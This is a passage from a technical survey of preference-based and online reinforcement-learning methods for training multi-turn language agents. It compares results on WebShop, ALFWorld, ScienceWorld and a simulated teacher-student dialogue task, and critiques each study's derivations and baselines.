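| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

ETO scored highest on all five tests, and its largest gain over imitation was 12 points, on the unseen ScienceWorld tasks. Individual results warrant some caution. On ALFWorld's seen test, for example, ETO scored 68.6 and imitation 60.0, a difference of 96 completed tasks against 84, or about one and a half standard errors if the two results are independent. The consistency of the gains is more persuasive, since ETO also beat imitation by 3 to 11 points with Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B on WebShop and both ScienceWorld tests.

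The best-of-10 row helps explain why filtered imitation gained so little. Even when the true score was used to pick the best of ten attempts, the imitation model completed only three more of the 140 seen ALFWorld tasks. Its attempts at a given task apparently tended to all succeed or all fail. If the same was true of the training tasks, the model's successes mostly covered tasks it could already do, and the new information was in its failures, which only ETO and PPO used.

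Most of the improvement still came from imitation. When Song and colleagues removed the expert attempts and let the untrained Llama learn WebShop from pairs of its own attempts, its score fell from 17.9 to 12.5. Filtered imitation without expert attempts raised the score to 48.4, and adding ETO afterwards raised it to 51.2. At least in this case, DPO needed a model that already did roughly the right thing.

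Performance eventually declined with more rounds in all three environments, and on ALFWorld the second and third rounds left the agent below its imitation starting point. Song and colleagues suspect that the model overfits to a narrow set of contrasts, because every round uses the same expert attempts and training tasks.

They also acknowledge that a whole-attempt pair treats the losing attempt as wrong from its first turn, even if the agent made its first mistake at the eighth. They also tried comparing single actions. They followed the expert up to some turn, let the agent act from there to the end, and used the final scores to decide which action was better at that turn. This cut the WebShop score to 8.3 with the original training settings, and to 62.8 with a lower learning rate and a stronger constraint to stay close to the reference policy. A likely cause is that a weak agent finishes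 each trial, so a good action can be labelled bad because of mistakes the agent makes later.

### When the normaliser cancels

DPO's single-turn derivation depends on a normalising term $Z(x)$ that is the same for both answers to a prompt. ETO keeps that argument by treating the whole attempt $\tau$ as one long output. The probabilities of the environment's replies are the same under the trained policy and the reference policy, so they drop out of the ratio between the two:

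$$G_\theta(\tau) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau \mid x)} = \sum_{t} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

The normaliser now sums over every possible attempt at the task. Both attempts in a pair start from the same instruction $x$, so the normaliser cancels and the loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta[G_\theta(\tau_w) - G_\theta(\tau_l)])$. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) uses the same sum over the agent's own turns. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) also starts from the whole-attempt form but notes that it provides only coarse supervision.

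When the output is a whole attempt, the reward-dependent factor in DPO's exact solution changes the probabilities of the environment's replies as well as the agent's actions. A policy can't change how the environment responds to a given action, for example by making a drawer contain the book more often. No policy can therefore achieve the exact solution if chance affects the replies.

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when the constraint applies to the policy at each turn instead. They start from the last turn, which is an ordinary single-turn problem, and move backwards. Each history $h_t$ then has its own normaliser $Z_t(h_t)$. Define $V_t(h_t) = \beta \log Z_t(h_t)$, which is the value of being in that situation: the reward the best policy can expect from there, less its KL penalty. Adding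 up the turns gives

$$r(\tau) = \beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)} + V_1(x) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\Big(V_{t+1}(h_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(h_{t+1}) \mid h_t, a_t\big]\Big)$$

A language model can supply the first sum. $V_1(x)$ is the same for both attempts, so it cancels. The last sum measures luck, meaning how much better each reply from the environment turned out than the agent could have expected. Computing it requires a model of the environment. But if the history and the action fully determine the reply, every term in this sum is zero and the loss reduces to ETO's, even when the two attempts differ in length.

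Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend the method, which they call M-DPO, for settings with little external randomness. They used it for mathematics with a code interpreter, where the same program gives the same output, and excluded the interpreter's messages from the loss. In each of three rounds, they sampled 30 solutions to each of 20,000 questions and paired a correct solution with an incorrect one. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, already fine-tuned by imitation, rose from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and from 46.1% to 51.2% on the harder MATH.

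WebShop probably comes close to meeting the condition, since the shop is the same in every task. ALFWorld fits less well, even though its simulator is deterministic. For example, the agent does not know which drawer holds the book, so the history does not determine what it will see when it opens one. An attempt that looked in the right drawer first may win the comparison through luck, and the training loss would still reinforce that choice.

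### Weighting the turns

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, took a different route. They argued that DPO suits only single-turn problems, because the normaliser depends on the current state and does not cancel over many turns. Their alternative, DMPO, replaces the constraint on the policy with a constraint on the occupancy measure $d^\pi(s,a)$. This is the discounted share of its time that an agent following policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, where a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 gives later turns less weight. The objective becomes

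$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi_\theta}}\big[r(s,a)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(d^{\pi_\theta}\,\|\,d^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big)$$

Constraining the states an agent visits is meant to limit compounding errors. After a mistake, this constraint favours actions that lead back to familiar states, whereas a constraint on actions alone provides little guidance on how to recover.

The solution has the same form as in DPO, except that it concerns one distribution over all pairs of states and actions. It therefore has a single normaliser $Z$ for every state:

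$$r(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{d^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{d^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s,a)} + \beta\log Z$$

DMPO next sums the rewards in each attempt with weights $\gamma^t$, counting turns from $t = 0$, and compares the two totals. Each total contains $\beta \log Z$ multiplied by $(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$, where $T$ is the attempt's length, so these terms don't cancel when the attempts differ in length. Shi and colleagues make them cancel by dividing each total by its own factor, which leaves one $\beta \log Z$ in each.

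Finally, the occupancy of the situation at turn $t$ depends on all the actions that led there. An early action therefore enters the sum many times and a late one only a few times. Collecting the terms gives DPO's loss with a weight on each turn:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_w-1}\phi(t,T_w)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^w \mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^w \mid s_t^w)} - \beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_l-1}\phi(t,T_l)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^l \mid s_t^l)}\Big), \qquad \phi(t,T) = \frac{\gamma^t\,(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^{T}}$$

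With $\gamma = 0.9$ and ten turns, the weight is 1 on the first turn, about 0.37 at $t = 5$ and about 0.06 on the last turn, $t = 9$. The weights add up to 4.6 for a ten-turn attempt and 9.7 for a fifty-turn attempt. A fifty-turn losing attempt therefore still counts about twice as much as a ten-turn winning one, rather than five times as much. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, only the first turn matters.

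Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation is not exact. Because an agent's state is its whole history, each state constrains which states can follow, and there may be no policy that can produce the ideal occupancy measure. They write that no loss can rigorously optimise the objective in general for multi-turn dynamic environments, and call DMPO "a good approximation".

In *SDPO*, Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) object to two steps. They say that the weights $\gamma^t$ count the discount twice, because the occupancy measure already includes it. This is debatable, since reinforcement learning ordinarily scores a trajectory by its discounted total reward. Their stronger objection is that Shi and colleagues divide by length because it makes $Z$ disappear, and give no separate reason why preferences should follow the resulting formula. The division changes the assumption about what a judge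 prefers, from the attempt with the higher total reward to the one with the higher average reward per turn.

Ma and colleagues avoid unequal lengths by comparing segments with the same number of turns, but their derivation also has a gap. Their definition of occupancy implies that early turns should appear in the sum more often than late ones, yet their final loss counts each turn once. Xiong and colleagues' argument seems the soundest of these, though it applies only where its assumption about randomness holds.

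### Testing the evidence for DMPO

Shi and colleagues used the same three environments and again took expert attempts as winners. The imitation model produced the losers, and many of these repeated the same action or contained meaningless words. In the "noisy" setting the researchers kept such attempts. In the "clean" setting they removed them. The noisy setting offers a direct comparison of the two losses, with average scores over three random seeds:

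| Test | Llama-2-7B, DPO | Llama-2-7B, DMPO | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 64.1 | 66.6 | 63.7 | 64.3 |
| ScienceWorld seen | 60.1 | 61.9 | 70.0 | 70.8 |
| ScienceWorld unseen | 57.6 | 58.4 | 62.9 | 65.1 |
| ALFWorld seen | 47.4 | 43.3 | 74.5 | 74.2 |
| ALFWorld unseen | 54.0 | 55.0 | 88.3 | 88.8 |

DMPO beats DPO in eight of the ten comparisons (five tests with each of two models), by at most 2.5 points. The largest difference between them is a 4.1-point loss for DMPO. Some of the gains are smaller than the reported spread between seeds. DMPO also had an extra setting to tune, $\gamma$, with ten candidate values.

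The clean setting looks better for DMPO at first, but the baselines raise questions. Both research groups trained Llama-2-7B on ScienceWorld, with these results:

| Method | Seen, ETO study | Seen, DMPO study | Unseen, ETO study | Unseen, DMPO study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 3.8 | 38.0 | 3.1 | 31.0 |
| Imitation | 67.4 | 56.8 | 53.0 | 56.0 |
| Filtered imitation | 71.6 | 71.6 (copied) | 54.3 | 54.3 (copied) |
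| ETO | 73.8 | 68.5 | 65.0 | 61.1 |
| DMPO | – | 72.4 | – | 61.7 |

Shi and colleagues re-ran imitation and ETO and took the other baseline scores from Song and colleagues. On the seen test, their re-run scores were lower than those Song and colleagues had published, by 10.6 points for imitation and 5.3 points for ETO. DMPO beat the re-run ETO but scored below the published ETO result on both tests.

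The comparison with filtered imitation has a similar problem. On the seen test, DMPO's 72.4 is barely above the copied filtered-imitation score of 71.6, but filtered imitation started from a much better imitation model. It gained 4.2 points over its starting model, while DMPO gained 15.6. Because the starting models differ so much, neither the final scores nor the gains compare the two methods fairly.

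Shi and colleagues appear to have misplaced a decimal point in the untrained model's scores. They print 0.380 and 0.310, but 3.8 and 3.1 out of 100 should be 0.038 and 0.031 on their scale. The error also affects their claim that fine-tuning improved on the untrained model by at least 49%. That is the increase from 0.380 to 0.568, whereas the increase from 0.038 would be about fifteenfold. The clean results also leave out ALFWorld, where DMPO had done worst.

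Ma and colleagues independently compared ETO's loss with DMPO's in SOTOPIA, a set of role-played social conversations such as negotiations, where GPT-4o rates from 0 to 10 how far the agent achieved its goal. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with each loss on identical pairs. When the agent talked with a copy of itself, it scored 8.29 with ETO's loss and 8.28 with DMPO's. With GPT-4o as the partner, the scores were 8.02 and 8.00. On a Mistral model, DMPO led by 0.04 and 0.03 in the same two settings. DMPO's weights may help when the losing attempts are long and degenerate, but they seem to make very little difference on ordinary pairs.

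### Which attempts to pair

In the DMPO experiments, the choice of losing attempts mattered more than the choice of loss function. Removing degenerate losing attempts raised DMPO's Llama-2 score by 3.5 points on WebShop and 10.5 on the seen ScienceWorld tasks. The best value of $\gamma$ was small when the losing attempts were noisy and larger when they were clean. This makes sense because a small $\gamma$ gives little weight to late turns, where an agent stuck in a loop keeps repeating itself.

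Length matters too, although Xiong and colleagues' derivation has no term for it. Shi and colleagues sorted the noisy losers into three groups by length, with equal numbers of pairs. On ScienceWorld with Mistral-7B, DPO's score dropped quickly as the losers got longer, and DMPO's held up. Ma and colleagues varied the lengths of the two segments directly:

| Turns in losing segment | Turns in winning segment | Goal score, agent with its own copy |
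|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8.40 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.34 |
| 1 | 3 | 7.77 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.07 |
| 3 | 1 | training collapsed |
| 5 | 3 | training collapsed |

They attribute this to the normaliser, which does not cancel when the two attempts differ in length. A simpler explanation may be that DPO can widen the gap between winner and loser by making every action in the loser less probable, and a longer loser has more actions to push down. If some of those actions were good, the agent loses the ability to do ordinary things. ETO's loss worked well enough on whole sessions of natural length, so moderate differences in length are apparently tolerable.

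Training on higher-scoring winners doesn't always produce a better agent. When Ma and colleagues used higher-scoring GPT-4-turbo conversations as winners in place of the agent's own best ones, the trained agent's score fell from 8.42 to 8.11. The model gave GPT-4-turbo's segments a much lower probability than the losing ones, which may have hindered learning. ETO's winners also come mostly from an expert, but its imitation stage should raise the probability the model gives them.

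Pairs of one winner and one loser also give no information about other ways to succeed. A shopper can reach the same charger through a brand page or by filtering search results by price. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, measured how much of this variety remains after training. They grouped successful attempts into distinct routes and divided the number of routes by the number of attempts. After imitation training, Alibaba's small model Qwen3-1.7B averaged 0.36 routes per attempt across WebShop and two game environments. DPO raised the success rate from 66% to 68% but reduced routes per attempt to 0.31. On WebShop alone, success stayed at 26% and routes per attempt fell from 0.17 to 0.12.

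Their remedy, Direct Diversity Optimization (DDO), starts with the data. It restores the environment to a point midway through a successful attempt, then has a much larger model take a different action there and continue to the end. The outcome determines the new branch's label. All the branches share a history, so comparing them is a single-turn problem and the normaliser cancels without further argument. DDO also avoids the weakness of ETO's action-level pairs, since a capable model finishes each trial.

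When one branch succeeds and the other fails, the loss treats the pair as DPO does. When both succeed, it sets target odds between them instead of labelling one as preferred. If the reference policy favours one branch four to one, the target is two to one, which makes the less usual route more likely than under the reference policy. DDO reached 76% success with 0.40 routes per attempt, and on WebShop it reached 36% with 0.22.

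The extra routes helped the DDO agent recover when an action was changed. In BabyAI, one of the games, Ko and colleagues took successful attempts, replaced one action in the middle with a different valid one, and let the same model continue. The DDO agent succeeded 75.2% of the time and the DPO agent 69.7%. Raising the DPO model's sampling temperature to 1.5 gave it nearly as much variety as the DDO model, 0.39, but its success rate was 67%.

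Much of the improvement came from the branching data, which raised ordinary DPO from 76% to 84% on BabyAI and from 78% to 94% on BabaIsAI. The method requires an environment that can return to an earlier state, such as a simulator, so it can't be used where actions are irreversible, such as sending an email.

### Online reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026

Song and colleagues chose preference pairs partly because they regarded online reinforcement learning as unstable and inefficient for language agents, and their PPO results seemed to confirm this. Their model completed 60% of the seen ALFWorld tasks before PPO training and 22.1% after it. A lack of successful attempts cannot explain the drop, since the model succeeded more often than not at the start.

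A year later, PPO worked on the same environment. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) trained two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with several online methods. They started from the ordinary instruction-tuned versions and used no expert attempts. With PPO, the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 14.8% to 80.4%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model started at 4.1% and reached 54.4% with PPO and 72.8% with GRPO. If every task had been equally hard, only about 28% of the smaller model's first groups of eight attempts would have contained a success, but it still learned.

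Their own method, GiGPO, uses agents' frequent returns to the same state to address credit assignment. The model makes eight attempts at a task from an identical starting state, and each attempt gets a GRPO advantage for its overall result. GiGPO then finds states that occur more than once, within an attempt or across several, and compares the actions taken from each.

Suppose one attempt reaches a page of search results, clicks the second item, goes back, clicks the first item and buys it successfully. Another attempt clicks "next page" from the same results and fails. With a discount of 0.9 per turn, the first item earns 0.9, the second item 0.73 and the next page 0. GRPO would give both clicks in the successful attempt the same credit, whereas GiGPO ranks the direct choice above the detour. The final advantage is the sum

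$$A(a_t) = A^{\text{attempt}} + \omega A^{\text{step}}$$

with $\omega = 1$ in all the experiments. More than 65% of ALFWorld states recurred during training, and the additional calculation took about half a second of a six-minute iteration. Where no state recurs, the second term is zero and the method reduces to GRPO. That may happen often outside simulators, where two visits to a page seldom look exactly alike.

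Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, returned to PPO with a critic. Theirs predicts the outcome at two levels, once before each turn and once before each token. The turn-level advantage sets the credit for a whole response, and the token-level advantages, after subtracting their average, only redistribute credit within it. The critic keeps just the first two of the model's 28 layers, which cut the time spent on the critic by about 87% on ALFWorld and 91% on WebShop. Success rates, in per cent:

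| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 4.1 | 14.8 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| PPO | 54.4 | 80.4 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO, without dividing by the standard deviation | 86.1 | 90.2 | 67.4 | 75.2 |
| VETTA | 91.9 | 95.5 | 73.8 | 76.0 |

On ScienceWorld, VETTA with the 7B model completed 52.2% of tasks, compared with 38.1% for GRPO. This result can't be compared with ETO's 65.0 because Chen and colleagues tested VETTA on all 1,819 official test variations, while Song and colleagues tested ETO without two long task types and capped the number of tests per type.

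VETTA's lead over GiGPO is less certain than it appears in the table. VETTA's spreads come from sampling one trained model three times, so they leave out variation between training runs. Chen and colleagues also chose the strength of VETTA's token-level credit separately for each benchmark. With the value they used for ALFWorld, the 1.5B model reached 59.7% on WebShop, below GiGPO's 67.4%.

Together, these results overturn the 2024 view that online reinforcement learning is too unstable for such tasks. It is harder to say whether it beats preference pairs, because neither Feng and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues trained ETO or DMPO on Qwen2.5. VETTA completed 95.5% of ALFWorld's 140 seen tasks and ETO completed 68.6%, but VETTA started from Qwen2.5, which completed about one in seven before training, while ETO started from Llama-2, which completed none. VETTA also learned from 19,200 of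 its own attempts, nearly six times as many as ETO used in its single round on ALFWorld, though it needed no expert.

The GRPO and DPO results closest in model size are on WebShop. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 56.8% success with GRPO, while Qwen3-1.7B reached 26% with DPO, even though Ko and colleagues counted a score of 0.9 as a success. The gap is large, but the studies used different prompts, training data and test tasks.

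The agents in the newer studies also saw less of their own history. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) follows Feng and colleagues' set-up and reports that it shows the Qwen2.5 model only its two most recent steps, whereas ETO's agent read the whole history. Training with a short history takes less computation, and the high scores agents still achieve suggest that these tasks seldom require them to remember much.

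The scores seem reproducible. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) re-ran GRPO and GiGPO on the 1.5B model and got 75.8% and 85.5% on ALFWorld, close to the original figures. Many other comparisons reuse published numbers, although the shared training code has changed. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports GiGPO results separately for the old and new versions of the code.

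High scores on these tests may also be weak evidence of general ability. In *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Qwen3.5-397B, a far larger and newer model, succeeded on only 17.2% of WebShop tasks without training on them. The 1.5B model trained with GiGPO reached 67.4%, probably in large part because it had learned how this one shop works.

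## A teacher and a student: judging single turns or whole conversations

In WebShop and ALFWorld, a program scores the finished attempt. Most conversations have no such program, so a judge has to compare either two replies to the same message or two complete conversations. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Lang and colleagues, 2024) argues for comparing complete conversations. It tests the idea on a simulated teacher and student, using a training method that doesn't score conversations individually.

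### Why a single turn is hard to judge

Their main example is the clarifying question. Users normally want a chatbot to answer directly, but if it lacks the information to answer well, it may do better to ask. A rater who sees only the question can't tell whether it was worth asking, because that depends on what the user says next and how the chatbot uses it. Similarly, a seller's high opening price may look like a mistake on its own but be part of a strategy that leads to a better sale.

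*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately supplies code that also converts the text to lower case and drops common words, which the user had not requested. The other first asks what the user needs. A language model that rated each reply alone for helpfulness gave the code the higher score. When a simulated user continued both conversations for two more turns, the question scored much higher because it led to code that passed every test.

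*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that developers normally ask raters to compare replies only to the final prompt of a conversation. If they collect a preference at every turn, the conversation continues from the chosen reply, so nobody learns where the rejected one would have led. *MUSIC* (2025) says that the focus on the final turn in standard preference datasets makes it harder to train reward models that can judge a whole conversation.

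Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, measured what the later turns add. Their model wrote six clarifying questions for each factual query, and they ranked the questions in two ways to make pairs for DPO. One ranking came from a reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn comparisons. The other ranking used a simulated user, who replied to each question before the model gave its final answer, and questions that led to more correct answers ranked higher. The scores below are F1 out of 100, which measures the overlap between the model's answers and the accepted ones.

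| Base model | Imitation only | DPO, question judged alone | DPO, question judged by the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma-7B | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Part of the gap may instead come from the second ranking's use of the correct answers, which the reward model did not have. The simulated user also had access to the intended answer. Zhang, Knox and Choi discarded replies that contained it word for word, but the remaining replies could still have given hints. Scores also rose on unambiguous queries, which should have needed little clarification (from 31.0 to 38.3 for Llama-2).

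### A simulated classroom

In Shani and colleagues' environment, Education Dialogue, a teacher explains a topic such as photosynthesis or the Cold War without knowing in advance which teaching style the student prefers. The student may prefer discussion, lectures, hands-on activities, or stories and games, and may become rude or anxious if the lesson takes another form. The teacher also has a favourite style of its own. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote the conversations, which last roughly 10 to 15 turns. The dataset contains 8,000 conversations on 77 topics, according to *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026), which reuses it.

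Shani and colleagues fine-tuned one T5 model to imitate the teacher and another to imitate the student. T5 is an older Google language model, and they used versions with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The two models could then hold new conversations, and the researchers trained the teacher with reinforcement learning.

Gemini Ultra also supplied the preferences. Its instructions were to look for qualities "other than whether the student was able to understand the topic". In a good lesson, according to these instructions, the teacher presents information clearly and enthusiastically and encourages questions, and the student feels comfortable challenging ideas.

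Shani and colleagues compared three kinds of feedback:

- **A judgement of each turn.** Gemini read the conversation so far and two possible replies by the teacher, and predicted which would lead to a better interaction.
- **A judgement of each turn after playing it out.** The teacher and student models continued the conversation from each of the two replies, and Gemini compared the finished conversations.
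- **A judgement of whole conversations.** Gemini compared two conversations on the same topic that had run separately from the first turn.

The turn-level baseline is stronger than a naive one because Gemini was instructed to think ahead. Playing out the replies removes the need to guess how the conversation would continue, but the two conversations are still identical up to the turn being judged, so only the third kind of feedback can show that a different opening would have worked better.

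### A fixed score or a moving opponent

RLHF turns such comparisons into a reward by fitting a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each conversation a single score. Some preferences can't be represented this way. Suppose a third of judges rank a lecture above a discussion and a discussion above a game, another third prefer discussion, then game, then lecture, and the last third prefer game, then lecture, then discussion. Two-thirds of the judges then prefer the lecture to the discussion, two-thirds prefer the discussion to the game, and two-thirds prefer the game to the lecture. No three scores can reproduce this cycle, and the best Bradley-Terry fit scores all three lessons equally. A teacher trained on that reward isn't penalised for lecturing every time, even though it would lose two out of three comparisons with a teacher who always plays games.

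Game theory offers a different goal. Let $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ be the probability that the judge prefers a conversation by policy $\pi$ to one by policy $\pi'$. Shani and colleagues look for

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

which is the policy that does best against its most dangerous opponent. No alternative beats it more than half the time. In the example, it is a teacher who chooses among the three lessons at random with equal probability, and who wins exactly half of the comparisons with each one. This is a Nash equilibrium, and it still exists when the preferences run in a circle. With the usual KL penalty, it is also unique.

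Their algorithm, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), approaches the equilibrium by having the policy compete with itself. It needs a value for each possible reply, a Q-function in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. Here that value depends on an opponent:

$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(h_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[P(\tau \succ \pi') - \beta\sum_{k=t}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid h_k)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid h_k)\big)\;\Big|\;h_t,a_t\Big]$$

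Suppose the teacher gives reply $a_t$ after history $h_t$, and $\pi$ then finishes the conversation $\tau$. The value of that reply is the probability that the judge prefers $\tau$ to a conversation by $\pi'$, minus the expected penalty for departing from the reference policy along the way. The conversation by $\pi'$ starts from the first turn, not from $h_t$, so if the teacher has already bored the student for five turns, even the best recovery may lose to most fresh conversations. The low value then counts against the opening turns that bored the student.

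At iteration $i$, MTPO uses the current policy as its own opponent and updates every reply's probability with a step size $\eta_i$:

$$\pi_{i+1}(a \mid h) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid h)^{\beta\eta_i}\;\pi_i(a \mid h)^{1-\beta\eta_i}\;e^{\eta_i Q^{\pi_i,\pi_i}(h,a)}$$

Replies that tend to win become more probable, while the first two factors keep the new policy close to the reference policy and the previous one. With $\eta_i = 2/(\beta(i+2))$, Shani and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the equilibrium:

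$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_i) \le \frac{32\,T\,C^2}{\beta^2\,(i+1)}$$

$C$ limits the size of the Q-values, and the KL divergence is measured over whole conversations. Doubling the number of iterations roughly halves the bound. The guarantee applies to the latest policy, whereas some similar results apply only to an average of all the policies so far.

The bound is too loose to be very informative about a training run of realistic length. Shani and colleagues trained for 50,000 steps and tried values of $\beta$ from 0.0025 to 0.1. With $\beta = 0.01$, ten turns and $C$ equal to 1, the bound after 50,000 exact updates is 64 nats. The algorithm starts at the reference policy, and they also show that the equilibrium is within $1/(2\beta)$, or 50 nats, of that policy.

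The version for language models also cannot compute exact Q-values, so a critic estimates them from sampled conversations, with one value per turn. It drops the algorithm's term that keeps each update close to the previous policy and relies on the penalty for moving away from the reference policy for stability. Shani and colleagues expect that restoring the term would help. The theorem also assumes that the judge's preference probabilities are known. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that most analyses of such games make this assumption, although in practice each preference requires a query.

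During training, a smaller T5 model replaced Gemini as the judge. It had been trained beforehand on Gemini's verdicts on pairs of conversations by the imitation-trained models. This judge stays fixed while MTPO's opponent improves, so its verdicts may become less reliable as the teacher changes, just as a reward model's scores do.

### What Gemini preferred

A variant called MTPO-τ generates both conversations from a blend of the current and reference policies. It did slightly better than plain MTPO, perhaps because the two conversations differ more and so provide more information. The table shows how often Gemini Ultra preferred the first model's conversations to the second's, in per cent, over 1,000 conversations:

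| Comparison | 770M models | 3B models |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-level RLHF over imitation | 79 | 71 |
| Conversation-level RLHF over imitation | 84 | 90 |
| MTPO-τ over imitation | 91 | 96 |
| Conversation-level RLHF over turn-level RLHF | 55 | 82 |
| MTPO-τ over conversation-level RLHF | 71 | 86 |
| MTPO-τ over turn-level RLHF | 72 | 95 |

The 95% may be slightly too high, since the published table also gives turn-level RLHF a 6.9% win rate over MTPO-τ, which would leave 93%. A weak baseline probably explains part of the 82%, since conversation-level feedback had a win rate of only 55% with the smaller models, and the turn-level method gained less over imitation at 3B than at 770M. The Gemini comparisons don't include a measure of variation between training runs.

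A larger set of comparisons, with three training runs per method and the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 XL as judge, included feedback obtained by playing each reply out. Surprisingly, RLHF with this feedback did no better than RLHF with Gemini's predictions, winning 48.5% of comparisons against it. Shani and colleagues suggest that such labels become biased as the teacher changes, because they reflect how the old teacher would have continued. Randomness in the student's responses may also have made the labels noisy. Conversation-level RLHF won 59% and 60% of comparisons with the two turn-level versions, with standard deviations of 5 to 6 points.

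These results provide little evidence that circular preferences explain MTPO's lead over RLHF. The eight models in the Flan-T5 comparison form a single ranking. In the Gemini results at 3B, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the 82% and 86% win rates predicts that MTPO-τ would beat turn-level RLHF 97% of the time, close to the published figure. Preferences between individual conversations could still be circular and average out, but one score per model describes the results fairly well.

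Results in the second environment, Car Dealer, are similar. A T5 model with 770 million parameters sells a car to a simulated customer, and the reward depends on the sale price. Shani and colleagues generated the preferences from that price with a Bradley-Terry model, so a single score for each conversation is enough to explain them. Standard reinforcement learning on the price earned an average reward of 58.4. With models learned from preferences, RLHF earned 53.2 and MTPO 58.6, each with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 either way over five runs. MTPO thus matched reinforcement learning on the price and beat RLHF, even though the theory gives it no special advantage in this setting. Shani and colleagues suggest that a model that compares two conversations generalises better than one that scores them separately. However, MTPO earned only 57.1 when it received the true preferences instead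 of the learned model's, so differences of a point or two may reflect details of training.

### Was it good teaching?

Gemini Ultra generated the conversations that the teacher and student imitated, supplied the labels and judged the final comparison. Shani and colleagues acknowledge this and define the goal as matching Gemini's preferences, which makes Gemini the right judge. The experiment is therefore good evidence about optimisation, at least for small models, but it involved no people and did not measure what a student had learned.

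The judge's instructions also reward active participation, although some of the simulated students prefer lectures. The instructions don't mention accuracy. In one sample conversation from Shani and colleagues, the teacher lists "Ottoman Russia" among the Central Powers of the First World War just after naming Russia as one of the Allies. The student later says it understands and thanks the teacher.

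Newer work on tutors tries to tie the reward to learning. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) also rewards the tutor for the whole conversation, since withholding an answer early can help the student later. It argues that models told to act confused make artificial errors and learn unnaturally well, so its student is a fixed model that makes real mistakes. *StudentSim* (2026) trains a tutor for a board game and scores the move a simulated student makes after reading the tutor's advice. This reward covers only the next move, but it measures what the student did with the advice. The paper reports gains in a study with people, though it presents the tutor as a proof of concept.

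### Later tests of turn-level and conversation-level feedback

Wu, Galley and colleagues returned to the idea of simulating what follows each reply, and got better results. For each reply, CollabLLM samples several possible continuations with a simulated user, scores each resulting conversation and averages the scores. The score combines success at the task, a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, and a penalty for length. On a document-writing task, simulating one to three turns ahead worked better than rewarding the immediate reply, even when the immediate reward combined the same components. Two turns balanced performance and computation well. Unlike Gemini's verdicts in Education Dialogue, the score includes a comparison with a known target document, which may be why simulation helped here.

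They also trained Llama-3.1-8B with several methods on this same kind of reward, which makes the study a useful comparison of the three families:

| Training | Documents (similarity to target) | Code (pass rate, %) | Mathematics (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| None, but prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| Imitation of the highest-scoring replies | 35.2 | 11.7 | 13.5 |
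| Imitation, then PPO | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | 36.4 | 12.3 | 15.5 |
| DPO on a fixed dataset, then online | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 |

PPO did best on documents and code, and online DPO did best on mathematics. The mathematics set had only 200 problems, so the three-point gap between imitation and online DPO amounts to at most six problems. The two online methods also had an extra stage of training. Imitation did barely better than prompting the untrained model to ask questions.

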